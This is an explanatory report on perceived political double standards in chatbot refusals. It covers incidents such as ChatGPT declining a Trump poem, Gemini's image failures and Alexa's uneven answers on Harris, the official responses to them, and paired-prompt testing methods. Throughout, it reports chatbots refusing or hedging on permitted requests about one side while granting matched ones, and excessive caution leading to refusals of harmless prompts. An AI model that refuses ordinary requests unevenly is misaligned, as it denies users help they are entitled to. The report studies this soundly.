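# Perceived chatbot double standards, political backlash and the regulation of AI developers

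## What a refusal double standard is and how it could lead to regulation

A chatbot applies a refusal double standard when it declines a request about one politician, party or group but grants the same request about another. Users began to complain about this soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and American officials have since written executive orders, contract rules and bills against political bias in AI models. The best-known example involves poems about Donald Trump and Joe Biden. On 31 January 2023 Henry Brechter, managing editor of AllSides, a website that rates the political lean of news outlets, asked ChatGPT for a poem admiring each man. According to AllSides' *Biased AI?*, ChatGPT wrote the Biden poem but declined the Trump one on the ground that it should not glorify "individuals who have been associated with divisive and controversial actions or statements". A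 tweet showing a similar pair had drawn 29 million views by early February 2023, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*.

A chatbot refuses a request when it wholly or partly declines to do what the user asked. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, count a reply as a partial refusal if it carries out the request but adds a disclaimer or an ethical objection. A refusal asymmetry is a difference in how often a chatbot refuses requests that differ only in the political side or group they concern. The two poems are an example of a one-sided refusal, in which the chatbot refuses exactly one of two matched requests. A single pair can suggest an asymmetry but cannot establish a difference in rates, so researchers run paired-prompt tests, which send a model many such pairs and compare the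 answers. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test based on international conflicts, the share of pairs with a one-sided full refusal ranged from 0% to 18%, depending on the model.

People can disagree about whether two requests match. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides, such as Obama with Reagan, or gun control with Second Amendment rights, but a critic can always object that the facts about the two differ. The chatbot's own explanation for a refusal is little help either. In another trial of the Trump poem, which Fox News quoted, ChatGPT refused on the grounds that it could not have opinions about any specific person, a reason that would have ruled out the Biden poem too.

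### Complaints that public debate runs together

A chatbot has a political slant if the content of its answers favours one political side, whether or not it refuses anything. In spring 2023, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT whether Biden was a good president and, separately, whether Trump had been one. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that ChatGPT began both answers by claiming to be neutral, but went on to mention several "notable accomplishments" only in the answer about Biden.

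Slanted answers now seem to be more common than political refusals, at least in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested the company's large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) on about 500 questions and used another model to grade the answers. Political refusals were rare. The models more often presented opinions as their own, covered one side more fully or amplified a user's charged language. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own models. It also scored each answer separately instead of comparing answers to matched questions from opposing sides, so the result shows how rarely ChatGPT refuses political questions, but only indirectly whether it refuses one side more.

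A single pair of matched requests can show both refusal and slant. When Phan and colleagues asked for criticism of Islam, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined to write a "blanket attack" on any religion and offered to criticize particular laws, governments and extremist movements. When they asked for criticism of Christianity, it wrote a ten-point indictment of the religion's institutions and teachings. Refusing both requests would have removed the asymmetry but helped nobody, so Phan and colleagues score helpfulness separately from framing. Even-handedness means giving matched requests from different sides equal help, depth and respect.

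A chatbot can also make factual errors that benefit no party. Semafor found that in early 2023 ChatGPT gave several names for the record holder at crossing the English Channel on foot. Images that alter history are a different problem. Google paused its Gemini chatbot's pictures of people in February 2024, and Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Tuning meant to show a range of people had ignored cases where a range made no sense, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts. Of these problems, only the refusals could amount to a refusal asymmetry.

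Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed in July 2025, gives three examples of bias, each a different kind of complaint. It says that one model changed the race or sex of historical figures, another refused requests for images celebrating white people's achievements but granted the same request for other races, and a third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Only the second is a refusal asymmetry.

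"Woke" once meant alert to racial injustice. Critics now use it for progressive views on race and sex that they believe institutions impose on everyone else. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its target, and under that heading it includes distorted facts about race or sex, manipulated representation in outputs, and concepts such as critical race theory and unconscious bias. "Woke" was already being used loosely before the order. In early 2023, Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* grouped the Trump poem with ChatGPT's definition of a woman and its criticism of fossil fuels. Someone who calls a model woke may therefore be complaining about a refusal, left-leaning answers, or a clumsy attempt to correct for race and sex.

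### How an asymmetry can arise without anyone intending it

The conservative commentator Alexander Zubatov thought someone at OpenAI had a "thumb on the scale". People at the company told Semafor that they had no rule or training to make ChatGPT avoid Trump. They had an interest in saying so, but a chatbot can refuse one-sidedly without anyone intending it.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, a stage called pre-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training text of three model families and found left-leaning documents 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, although most documents leaned neither way. Across eight policy issues, stances in the text correlated strongly with stances the models expressed (r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation).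 These findings concern political slant, and training text must affect refusals less directly. Semafor suggested that because much online text about Trump is vitriolic and human raters had marked down incendiary answers, the model may have failed to distinguish Trump himself from the vitriol about him.

Such ratings are part of post-training, the later stage of training that uses human or automated feedback to shape how a model answers and what it refuses. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes reviewers who rate sample answers under written guidelines. The model then generalises to requests the guidelines didn't cover. OpenAI instructed reviewers in the guidelines not to favour any political group, and called any bias that emerged anyway "bugs, not features".

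Raters' preferences can still influence a chatbot's answers. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer raters would prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave three reward models 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, and all three scored the left-leaning ones higher on average. Most of the reward models that the researchers trained only to tell true statements from false ones leaned the same way. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with public opinion surveys, including UltraRM, which Fulay and colleagues had found to lean left. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. The direction of the raters' influence evidently depends a good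 deal on how it is measured.

Researchers also disagree about how much each stage of training contributes. Ceron and colleagues found political stances already present in most models before post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, traced the bias to post-training. They made seven models choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably, before and after post-training, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly neutral on China to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The findings may differ because bias on domestic policy and bias on disputes between states arise at different stages. Neither study measured how often models refused to answer.

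Safety policies on protected groups are a more direct route to a double standard. Khorramrouz and Levy inserted 41 groups into 800 hostile templates and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The models generally refused requests about Jews, Muslims, Mexicans and transgender people more often than requests about men, Americans and Christians, though GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. All the requests were malicious, so the models' mistake was complying with any of them. But a user who gets the hostile essay about Christians and not the one about Muslims may well see the difference as partisan. Models can also refuse because of a prompt's wording rather than its meaning. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about demographic groups in English and none in Swahili.

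After training, a developer can add a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) and filters (separate programs that block certain inputs or outputs), so two products built on the same model may refuse different things. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), instructions to adopt a persona and changes in wording both altered how often models wrongly refused. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Gemini refused 98% of brief German questions about Swiss popular votes, but 13% when the prompt gave full context.

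Chance also plays a part, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, twenty times each under varied settings. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, did not get the same decision every time. Suppose a model refuses each of two matched requests with the same probability *p*. Sending the pair once then produces exactly one refusal with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 10% and 50% when *p* is 50%. A model that treats both sides alike can therefore still produce many screenshots that appear to show bias. Larsen's rates may not hold for political prompts, but the calculation applies to both kinds. Chance is a poor explanation of the Trump poem refusal, however, since AllSides and Fox News both obtained it that winter and Brookings obtained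 it again in mid-April.

### The social media precedent

Americans had already spent years arguing over bias in social media. In his first term, Trump accused the platforms of silencing conservatives and threatened to "strongly regulate, or close them down", according to Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025). Congress then held hearings but passed no new laws. The companies made concessions anyway, according to Platformer's column *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (July 2025): Meta stopped fact-checking political speech, YouTube stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election, and X restored the accounts of right-wing activists. X is the weakest example, since its new owner, Elon Musk, favoured the change himself.

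Lawyers use the term "jawboning" for informal government pressure on a private company to change what it says or carries. Republicans and Democrats have each accused the other party of it. Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government for pressing social media platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and vaccines. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court held that the states lacked standing because they could not prove that the pressure had harmed them.

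In July 2025, Trump extended the older complaint about social media moderation to AI, saying "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models." The parallel is imperfect because a social network's moderators decide whether to remove what another person has posted, whereas when a chatbot refuses, the company's own product declines to write something that the user is still free to write.

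### Five links from an incident to a changed model

The causal claim is that publicised incidents lead people to perceive bias, officials act on this perception, and developers change their models in response. These changes either improve practice or impose a new viewpoint. Each step in this sequence needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would break it |
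|---|---|---|
| An incident is publicised | Dated records of a matched pair, which other people reproduce over repeated trials | The refusal disappears on repetition, or the requests differ in more than political side |
| People perceive bias | Experiments in which seeing the incident raises perceived bias | Perceptions follow party loyalty and are the same among people who never saw it |
| Officials respond | Orders, letters or bills that cite the incident, and records of why officials acted | Officials made the same demands beforehand, or cite unrelated complaints |
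| Developers change their models | Dated changes after an official act, with company records that tie the change to it | The change came first, or customers' complaints explain it better |
| Practice improves, or a new viewpoint replaces the old | For improvement: fewer one-sided refusals and more help for both sides. For imposition: answers that shift towards the officials' own views | No lasting change in refusals or slant in independent tests |

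Officials may also act over the content of a chatbot's answers, even when there is no refusal to object to. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with consumer-protection claims because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Platformer pointed out that Bailey's demand was the logical opposite of the usual charge of censorship.

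Developers may act before officials do. Brookings found that ChatGPT would write the Trump poem by early May 2023, more than two years before Executive Order 14319. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tweeted that February that the company was working on more neutral default settings. Public embarrassment, or the wish to keep conservative customers, could have been enough to prompt the change. Crediting the government with a later change requires showing that the company would not have made it anyway.

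The two outcomes in the last link can also occur together. A developer that wants federal contracts must meet the Unbiased AI Principles, the purchasing standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in Trump's order. Its model might then refuse fewer conservative requests and also defer more to the administration. Tests that only compare refusals across American parties would show an improvement, and would miss the pattern in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), which covers a study where major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world.

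## The incidents that officials cited

Executive Order 14319 lists three examples of bias without identifying a model, date or source. Two match reports from February 2024 about Google's Gemini. A state attorney general complained to Google that month about much the same behaviour, and a member of Congress was still citing it in September 2025 in support of a bill.

### Gemini and the executive order

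The White House's published order lists the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings among the figures whose race or sex "one major AI model" changed. The model was almost certainly Gemini. Google had added image generation to it about three weeks before the complaints peaked, and Gizmodo (2024) described its pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics including Elon Musk had called Google "woke" over such images. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Gemini carried out these requests badly but did not refuse them.

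The order attributes the refusal to celebrate white people's achievements to "another AI model", but news outlets blamed Gemini for that too. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* carried a headline about Gemini refusing to show "pictures, achievements of White people", which is close to the order's wording. The order therefore probably attributes one product's failures to two. If the reports were accurate, this was a true refusal asymmetry, although Gizmodo called the refusal only "apparent".

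The remaining example, a model that would not approve of "misgendering" someone to stop a nuclear apocalypse, concerns slant because the complaint is about a moral judgement. The order doesn't identify the model or the question, so readers can't tell whether the user had demanded a one-word answer or how the model would have answered a comparable dilemma from the other side.

In his explanation on 23 February, Raghavan blamed careless tuning and excessive caution. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini for variety because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. But he said a user who specified "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have received exactly that. He also denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group.

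This explains the Vikings better than it explains the refusals. A model that was too cautious would have refused requests for images of Black and white families alike. Gemini may have learned to associate praise of white people with racist propaganda, much as OpenAI's model may have associated Trump with the vitriol about him, but Raghavan did not say so.

In a letter of 28 February, six days after the pause, Montana's Republican attorney general, Austin Knudsen, asked Google to explain why Gemini "refused to create pictures of white families or couples" while creating pictures of other families (Montana Department of Justice, 2024). He cited a Fox Business report for this claim. His other examples, for which he cited news stories and posts on X, included the images of popes and the Founding Fathers, hedged answers about Hamas, doubts about the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory,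 and a refusal to give information about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Knudsen's main legal theory was consumer deception. Google had promised "high-quality and accurate information" in its published principles, so a product that put politics before accuracy might break Montana's consumer-protection law. He added that making employees build a racially discriminatory system might create a hostile workplace. In one of the letter's fifteen numbered questions and requests, Knudsen asked whether Google secretly added terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to users' prompts. Part of his evidence was a post in which Gemini described an "internal prompt modification" step. A chatbot's description of its own workings is weak evidence, but Knudsen also quoted a press report that OpenAI had used a similar technique for images since July 2022.

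He also suggested that Google was giving in to pressure from the Biden administration and China. For the first claim, he cited a May 2023 meeting between Vice President Kamala Harris and four chief executives, and a White House blueprint that asked developers to assess their systems' effects on a list of groups that omitted white people and men. He placed the blueprint after the meeting, although the White House had published it in October 2022. His case for outside pressure relied on a resemblance between Gemini's answers and what each government might have wanted, and he asked Google for the communications that could have proved it.

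*Congresswoman Harriet Hageman Introduces the FAIR Act to Safeguard Truth and Objectivity* (2025), published by her office in September 2025, cited Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers as proof that worries about bias "are not hypothetical". The product that made the images was no longer available by then. Hageman is a Wyoming Republican, and her bill covers what AI the federal government may use. Her office added that Adobe's image generator, Firefly, had later made similar historical errors.

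### The Trump poem and Alexa's answer about Harris

ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem about Trump drew a quick reply from OpenAI but little response from government. A tweet that went viral on 1 February 2023 showed a request for a poem about Trump's "positive attributes", and Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and since left, called the result "a serious concern". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day that more neutral settings would be "harder than it sounds", according to Semafor. OpenAI's researchers had already noticed a class of requests that the model refused but should have answered.

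Two weeks later OpenAI published its account of how reviewers rate a model's answers. Fortune (2023) observed that OpenAI acknowledged complaints about political bias and did not deny the bias, but gave no examples. Fortune itself suggested the poems as an example.

Neither the executive order nor the letters from Montana and Missouri mention the poems, although several people had reproduced the refusal and the two requests were more alike than those in most such comparisons. ChatGPT's change of behaviour by May 2023 does not explain the omission, because the order refers to Gemini's images even though Google had withdrawn them long before Trump signed it.

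An equally clear case involved Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, two months before the 2024 presidential election. On 3 September a right-wing account on X posted a video of a woman asking Alexa why she should vote for Trump. Alexa replied that it could not promote a party or candidate, but when asked about Harris, it praised her "proven track record of accomplishments" and her place as the first female vice president. Other users got the same uneven answers, and Trump's spokesman Steven Cheung accused Amazon of election interference, according to The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024).

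Journalists repeated the test that day. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote* reported that Alexa twice declined to argue for Trump, in different words each time. Graham (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, cited this article the next day in a letter to Amazon's chief executive. He wrote that many conservatives regarded the exchange as "exhibit A" of technology companies' bias towards liberal causes, and demanded to know what had happened and what Amazon would do about it.

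Amazon's explanation is unusually specific because its representatives had to brief staff of the House Judiciary Committee. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* attributes the details to a person familiar with the briefing. Amazon's staff had written manual overrides, fixed replies that replace whatever Alexa would otherwise say, for questions about voting for Trump or Biden. When Biden left the race on 21 July and Harris entered it, nobody wrote one for her. Few users were asking Alexa for reasons to vote for Harris. It received 225 such requests between 21 July and 2 September, compared with 14,000 for Trump.

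According to internal documents obtained by The Washington Post, Amazon added software called Info LLM in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. The software wrote the answers that no override blocked, and at first Alexa made fewer errors on political questions with it. The two accounts are consistent. Amazon had a rule meant to treat candidates alike, applied it to a list of names, and failed to update the list.

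Amazon blocked the question about Harris within two hours of the video's appearance. The company apologised at the briefing and extended the overrides to all candidates and a number of other election questions. Alexa then treated the candidates equally, but it no longer helped voters who wanted the case for either one. The Post also found that Alexa's political errors had not all favoured one side, since in October 2023 it had repeatedly told users that the 2020 election was stolen, as Trump claimed. Cheung retorted that Amazon would never have caught the Harris error if nobody had posted it, and the internal discussions contain no sign that Amazon had noticed the error before the video appeared.

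### Missouri's letters about a ranking

Missouri officials objected to opinions that chatbots had given. On 23 June 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative Media Research Center, asked six chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI ranked Trump last. Musk's Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek ranked him first, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to rank anyone.

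The researchers considered the low rankings absurd, given that Trump had moved the American embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states, and had Jewish family members. They also objected that ChatGPT and Meta AI had ranked Biden first without mentioning that the Anti-Defamation League's count of antisemitic incidents rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024. Some of the answers were poor. Meta AI's answer included the caveat that its search results contained no direct information on Biden's stance. It also ranked Trump lower partly for threatening Harvard University's tax status over alleged antisemitism, which is an odd reason to rank him low on antisemitism.

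The Media Research Center announced the results on 26 June in a post that the Washington Examiner reproduced. According to the post, three chatbots had called Trump "the most anti-Semitic" of the five presidents. That overstated the finding, because Meta AI's answer was that he had gone too far in opposing antisemitism.

As a test of bias, the exercise had several weaknesses. It used one prompt on one day, with no matched question that might have shown whether the chatbots applied different standards to different presidents. Four of the chatbots could search the web, but the researchers used DeepSeek without search, so the chatbots had different information. In *How NOT to test AI models*, Strom called the prompts "misplaced and poorly designed". Only Copilot refused, and its refusal covered all five presidents equally.

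The ranking also depends on what counts as evidence. When the Jewish Telegraphic Agency put the question to ChatGPT for *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, the chatbot cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" about bankers, and his charge that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal. The Media Research Center had relied mostly on policy towards Israel. Someone who judges presidents by their remarks and associates can rank them differently from someone who judges them by foreign policy, even if both have their facts right.

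Missouri's attorney general treated the matter as a question of fact. In a 9 July letter to Microsoft, signed by his acting chief of staff, Bailey (2025) wrote that three of the six chatbots "(including Microsoft's own Copilot) rated President Donald Trump dead last". The footnote to that passage cites the Media Research Center's article, which reports that Copilot refused to answer. Google, OpenAI and Meta also received letters. *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that all the letters opened with the same Mark Twain quotation. The office may therefore have simply changed the product's name in a template. It sent no letter to the companies whose chatbots had ranked Trump first.

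The Missouri Attorney General's Office was partly right about Copilot in its press release *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. It listed Copilot among the chatbots that had given "deeply misleading answers", but named only the other three as having ranked Trump last. It also accused Gemini and other chatbots of "barely concealed radical rhetoric" about the country's founding, without giving an example.

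Bailey relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which forbids false advertising and other deceptive business practices. He reasoned that if a company presents its chatbot as a neutral source of facts, biased answers could make that claim false. Knudsen had quoted a promise by Google, but Bailey's letter to Microsoft quotes no advertisement or other statement by the company. Bailey also warned that Microsoft might lose the federal "safe harbor" for neutral publishers if its chatbot gave biased answers, apparently referring to Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, replied that this protection depends on who created the content, not on whether it is neutral.

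The letter asked for "voluntary compliance" with four demands. It asked Microsoft whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour anyone over politics, and whether it had reason to believe that they did so in practice. It also asked for all documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "deliberately curated response", and all records of the rationale, training data and weighting behind Trump's unfavourable ranking. Platformer pointed out that this could cover virtually every document about how a company trains a model. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported a deadline of 23 July, but the Microsoft letter asked only that the company get in touch if it needed more than 30 days.

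Brown, who writes for the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that no honest judge would find an objective answer to which president is best on anything. She thought the purpose was to burden the companies and perhaps to find something embarrassing. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, similarly told Platformer that internal emails mocking conservatives can be used to shame a company into changing its policies, even if the state has no case. Douek and another First Amendment scholar also thought the companies had a strong legal position.

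None of the companies publicly contested the letters. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply. *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, an article by the free-speech group FIRE, reports that Bailey has since left office and that no lawsuit followed. FIRE believed the threat had "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise ChatGPT's answers, but did not identify any answer that had changed.

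### Jim Jordan's search for pressure from the Biden administration

Four months before Missouri's letters, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, took up the suspicion that Knudsen voiced about Gemini. On 13 March 2025 he wrote to sixteen technology companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic and Meta. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation to learn whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" them to censor speech, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reported that the request covered five years and included efforts against "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination".

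These letters seem to have been requests, although Engadget and Platformer both called them subpoenas, which are legally binding. The House Judiciary Committee's index, *Letters*, lists all sixteen as letters "for information", but labels other letters, eight from 26 February and one from 6 March, as subpoenas. A year later, in March 2026, the index lists ten letters "on Subpoena" to companies including OpenAI and Musk's xAI, without giving their subject.

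Jordan was investigating what the Biden administration had asked of developers. If he had found that officials pressed Google to tune Gemini for diversity, the images would have been partly a result of jawboning. The letters show only that he suspected such pressure.

### Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi

India's government reacted to a Gemini answer on 23 February 2024, the day Raghavan published his explanation of the images. A journalist had asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and similar questions about Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. According to NewsDrum, Gemini discussed accusations against Modi but gave no clear answer about the other two. *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses*, published by afaqs!, reported that Gemini had "labelled" Modi a fascist. In Storyboard18's milder account, Gemini wrote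 that Modi "has been accused".

If the screenshots were complete, this was a one-sided refusal involving politicians of different countries. Gemini could have avoided it by discussing the accusations against all three men or none of them. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, objected only to what Gemini had written about Modi. He called it a direct violation of India's rules for online intermediaries and of "several provisions of the Criminal code", as Deccan Herald's *Is Modi fascist?* also reported.

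In March, with a general election approaching, the government issued an advisory telling AI platforms not to permit "any bias or discrimination" or threaten the electoral process. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done. The Internet Governance Project (2024), which describes these events, places the advisory after the Modi answer but does not show that the answer led to it. Bailey's letters resemble this case more than they resemble Graham's, because Bailey and the Indian official both objected to criticism of their own side's political leader by calling it biased.

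### How far the cases can carry the argument

| Case | Was it a refusal asymmetry? | First official use, with the time since publicity |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's poems | Yes | None in the executive order or the state letters |
| Gemini on Modi | Yes, but the minister objected to the answer | Minister's post, within days |
| Gemini's images | Only the refusals of white subjects | Montana's letter, 6 days after Google's pause |
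| Alexa on Harris | Yes | Graham's letter, 1 day |
| Ranking on antisemitism | No | Missouri's letters, 13 days |

The officials' footnotes show which incidents they used. Graham cited one article, Bailey cited another, and Knudsen cited more than a dozen news stories and posts. These citations do not prove that the incidents happened as the officials described them, and Bailey's description was wrong about Microsoft.

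The incidents also do not show how common the behaviour was. People post the answers that shock them and leave out the ordinary ones, so a viral screenshot doesn't show how often each occurs. Alexa is a rare exception because Amazon disclosed that users had made 225 requests about Harris over 43 days, or about five a day. The video drew millions of views, so far more people learned of the bias from X than could have encountered it by asking Alexa. Nobody has published similar figures for Gemini's refusals or ChatGPT's poems.

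Whether an incident caused a policy is even harder to establish. It is hard to imagine Graham writing to Amazon on 4 September 2024 without the Alexa video, so an incident can plausibly explain when a letter is sent and which company receives it. It is less clear that incidents determine the direction of policy. Bailey presented his letters as a continuation of his campaign against social media censorship, which began in 2022. Trump signed his order 17 months after Gemini's images appeared, once his party had regained the White House, and the people who wrote it could have picked examples to suit a policy they already wanted. Drafts of the order, or their testimony, might show whether they would have proposed the same rules if Gemini had drawn the Founding Fathers correctly.

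## Controlled tests of whether chatbots refuse one political side more

The incidents that officials cited were single exchanges. Researchers have since sent chatbots many thousands of matched requests and counted the refusals. They found refusal asymmetries that differ greatly between models. When a model's refusal rate depends on the politics of the person asking, it is more often higher for conservatives, although Claude Opus 4.8 is a clear exception. Most of the public argument is about whether chatbots refuse requests about Republicans more often than requests about Democrats, and there is much less evidence on that question.

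### How a paired-prompt test works

Testers first write pairs of requests that differ only in political side. *Poli-Bias* has some of the closest matches. In one of its scenarios, a country's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building in "Eastville" in 2028, killing 106 civilians from another country. The two versions differ only in whether Russia or Ukraine is the attacker. Tests of party politics cannot match requests so closely. Phan and colleagues took 50 pairs of counterparts, such as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and put each name into five request templates with four judgements to support (good, bad, right and wrong), making 1,000 pairs of requests.

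Chatbot answers vary by chance, so the tester has to repeat each request or remove the randomness. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, held 50 conversations with each chatbot for every combination of topic and type of user. *Poli-Bias* instead had the models nearly always choose the most probable next word, which makes a result reproducible but ties it to one exact wording.

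Next, the tester labels each answer as a full refusal, a partial refusal or compliance. Khorramrouz and Levy first searched for stock phrases of refusal, which identified about 72% of all answers as full refusals. The model under test then labelled the rest. Two graduate students independently checked 500 answers, and the automatic labels scored about 92% against theirs on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, added a label for irrelevant or nonsensical answers, which a careless tester might count as refusals. They labelled the answers with GPT-4o, which agreed with the majority view of three AI judges on 97% of answers from a Llama model but only 86% of those from OLMo 7B. GPT-4o was itself one of the three judges, so its agreement with independent judges would probably be lower.

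Finally, the tester compares the two sides using two measures. The refusal gap is one side's refusal rate minus the other's, and the one-sided refusal rate is the share of pairs in which the chatbot refuses exactly one request. If a chatbot refuses only the conservative request in a share *c* of pairs and only the liberal request in a share *l*, the refusal gap is *c* − *l* and the one-sided refusal rate is *c* + *l*. Pairs in which it refuses both requests cancel out of the gap. A chatbot can therefore have many one-sided refusals but no refusal gap if they fall equally on both sides.

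### Why a screenshot proves little

Suppose an unbiased chatbot independently refuses each request with 20% probability. It will refuse only the conservative request in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of pairs, and only the liberal request in another 16%, so it will refuse exactly one request in 32% of pairs.

Someone who wants to show bias against conservatives needs just one pair in which the chatbot refuses only the conservative request. The chance of not finding one in 20 attempts is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, so the search succeeds about 97% of the time. Someone looking for bias against liberals would have the same chance with the same chatbot.

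Now suppose the chatbot is biased and refuses 25% of conservative requests but 15% of liberal ones. The refusal gap is 10 percentage points, yet the one-sided refusal rate is 32.5%, almost the same as before. The difference is that the one-sided refusals are now split unevenly, with the chatbot refusing only the conservative request in 21.25% of pairs and only the liberal one in 11.25%. A tester who reports only the one-sided refusal rate would miss the bias.

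Measuring the gap in refusal rates precisely takes far more pairs of prompts than most people try. If a chatbot refuses only one of the two prompts in 32% of pairs, a tester needs about 490 independent pairs to measure the gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 20 pairs, the margin of error is about 25 points.

When refusals are rare, chance produces fewer misleading pairs. At a refusal rate of 1%, someone who tries 20 pairs has an 18% chance of finding one where the chatbot refuses only the chosen side's request. But popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and if a few thousand of them tried this, hundreds would find a pair to screenshot.

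### Refusals that depend on whom the request is about

*Poli-Bias* gave each of seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, 600 pairs of requests about countries in conflict or political tension. The tasks were to classify an action under international law, rate its severity, defend the attacker and defend the target. The last column of this table shows the one-sided refusal rate expected by chance if each model's refusals were independent and occurred at its overall rate.

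| Model | Answers refused in full | Pairs with a one-sided full refusal | Rate if refusals were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% | 33.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6% | 12.2% | 19.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

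GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B refused about equally often, but Qwen's one-sided refusal rate was nearly five times as high. When GPT-OSS-120B refused a scenario, it usually refused it whichever country attacked, so it was probably reacting to the violence. Every model that refused often had a one-sided rate well below the chance figure. This shows a limit of the screenshot calculation, which applies to requests that a chatbot sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. A model that always refuses some scenarios and never refuses others would have no one-sided refusals.

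Randomness cannot explain most of Qwen's result, since the researchers had removed it from nearly all pairs. But the cause may be knowledge of the world as much as favouritism. Qwen3.5-122B also rejected the premise of only one version in 22.3% of pairs, for instance by objecting that the events had never happened. Because Russia invaded Ukraine, a model may accept a story in which Russia attacks Ukraine and dispute the reverse. When the researchers told the models to treat the stated facts as accurate, one-sided rejections fell and both Qwen models treated the countries more evenly. Even if world knowledge explains the difference, a person who asks about one version still gets less help than a person who asks about the other. World knowledge also doesn't explain everything, since both Qwen models were especially uneven on scenarios involving China.

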